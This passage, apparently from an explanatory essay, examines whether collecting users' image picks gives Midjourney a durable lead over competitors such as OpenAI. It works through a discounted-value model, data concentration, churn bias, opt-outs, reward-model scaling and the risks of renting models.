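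In the basic version of the model, the winner is the company that can create more value from now on, counting future periods at a discount, and it keeps winning after that. The leader's existing data helps, but so does an entrant's ability to learn. Suppose both products are worth 10 without data, the leader has already learned all it can and now offers 14, and each period counts 10% less than the one before. The leader's total is then 140. Three entrants without any data would do as follows:

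| Entrant | Value in successive periods | Discounted total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns as much as the leader, quickly | 10, 12, 14, 14, ... | 134.2 | Leader |
| Learns as much as the leader, slowly | 10, 10.2, 10.4, ... up to 14 | 115.8 | Leader |
| Can learn more than the leader | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 18, ... | 161.9 | Entrant |

The quick learner could still win if its product started out about 0.6 better, while the slow learner would need to start about 2.4 better. A leader is therefore safer when learning is slow and continues to improve the product. If a model learns most of what it can from its first million picks, the leader improves quickly, but so will any competitor that collects a million picks.

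It also matters whose experience improves. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within a user, where it improves the product only for that customer. Midjourney's personal taste profiles are an example of the second kind. They give existing customers a reason to stay but don't benefit anyone who hasn't joined yet. Products that learn in both ways give their owners the most protection from competitors, because people who expect to stay with a product will want to join the one they expect to improve most from other users' data.

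The basic model assumes that customers know how good both products are, which was not true of Google users and Bing. Klein and colleagues summarize a competing theory in which entrants fare worse. In that theory, user data makes innovation cheaper, so the leader can copy a challenger's improvement at lower cost and regain its lead. Potential challengers foresee this and don't invest. The theories' predictions differ partly because one is about setting prices and the other is about investing in new ideas.

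Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* adds that data protects a leader only if competitors can't find a substitute or copy the resulting improvements. This is a problem for image generators, since outsiders such as the HPSv3 team could collect Midjourney users' picks from Discord. A competitor can also hire labelers or use public votes. Months of data on how people use a tool they rely on for work will be harder to replace.

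### Has the loop worked for Midjourney?

Midjourney's Discord community grew from about 1 million members in August 2022 to 21 million in May 2025 (Kayman and Segal, 2025, *Midjourney*). These figures overstate how many people supply picks, because anyone can join the server but only subscribers can generate images. The company reportedly made $300 million by 2024 (Pillay, 2025, *David Holz*).

We would expect this growth if Fan's loop were working, but there are other explanations. Image generators in general were new and improving. Midjourney's users could also see and build on each other's pictures, and a lively community attracts people even if the company never trains on their picks.

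The comparison with competitors is less favorable to the loop. In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, built into GPT-4o. By May it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where people compare images without knowing which model made them. It beat Midjourney, which had been collecting picks for more than three years. OpenAI had offered earlier image generators and had an enormous number of chat users, but when the new model launched, nobody outside the company had chosen between its images.

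So a long head start in image users wasn't enough to keep Midjourney in first place. But the ranking predates version 8 and can't isolate the effect of usage data. OpenAI had raised $61 billion by then, while Midjourney was self-funded and had a small team. The companies also used different models and training images. Midjourney might have ranked much lower without its users' ratings.

The people voting on a leaderboard also differ from Midjourney's subscribers. Kayman and Segal thought Midjourney still led in style and artistic control, which may be what its customers pay for. A company's leaderboard rank may therefore not reflect how well it serves its own users or whether it can attract new ones.

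Studies of reward models suggest that training on more picks helps only a little, though they can't show this conclusively. HPSv3 was trained on about 2.5 times as many pairs as PickScore and started from a larger model, but it was only about 2 points more accurate at predicting users' choices.

Midjourney could test the loop directly by repeating the Cliqz experiment with its own data. It would train copies of one model on 1%, 10% and 100% of its users' picks, then give each copy to randomly chosen new subscribers for several months. If subscribers with the 100% copy preferred its images, stayed longer and brought in more friends than those with the 10% copy, more data would still be attracting more users. If they preferred the images but didn't stay longer or bring in more friends, the extra data would have improved the product without attracting more users.

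### What can weaken the loop

Picks may not represent the typical user, because a small group can supply most of them. If 5% of a service's users make 200 picks each and the rest make 10, that 5% supplies just over half of the data. Midjourney gave its most active raters free GPU time, which probably made its ratings more concentrated. A developer can count each user equally, regardless of how many picks they made, but this doesn't correct for the absence of people who have already left.

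When dissatisfied users leave, a narrow taste can look more popular than it is. Suppose 60% of users like glossy pictures and 40% like plain ones, and the model mostly makes glossy ones. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave with each new version, and nobody replaces them, 76% of the remaining users will like glossy pictures after three versions. The log will then make the company's focus on glossy pictures look justified. Some of the remaining users will also have learned to write prompts that suit the model.

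As outputs become more alike, users have less to choose from. If the model makes a plain picture only 1% of the time, about 96% of four-image grids won't include one, and picks from those grids can't show whether anyone wanted one. With more users, the company would collect more grids that do include one, but the company would learn much faster by deliberately adding some unusual images.

Many products let users keep their data out of training, and companies with confidential work have the strongest reason to do so. If people opted out at random, the developer would lose only a little precision. Suppose instead that only professionals opt out. They are 20% of users, and 80% of them prefer plain pictures to glossy ones, compared with 40% of everyone else. If half the professionals opt out, the developer loses data from only a tenth of its users, but the share who prefer glossy pictures rises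 from 52% to about 56% in the data that remains. Under the training formula from earlier, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that draws both styles equally often, the ideal policy would then make glossy pictures 9.3 times as often as plain ones, up from 2.2 times.

The company that collects users' choices may not own the model. If it rents the model from another developer, it usually can't retrain it freely. It can still use its data to choose between several outputs, as Chai did with its chatbot replies, or to decide which model to rent. But when the developer improves the model, competitors who rent it get the same improvement.

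Renting a model also makes a company dependent on its supplier, however many users the company has. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment at a smaller Chinese search engine that drew on the market leader's data for its search suggestions. When the researchers cut off that access, the click rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%. A company that loses access to a rented image model keeps its log of picks, but users made those picks from the old model's images, and the replacement will make different mistakes.
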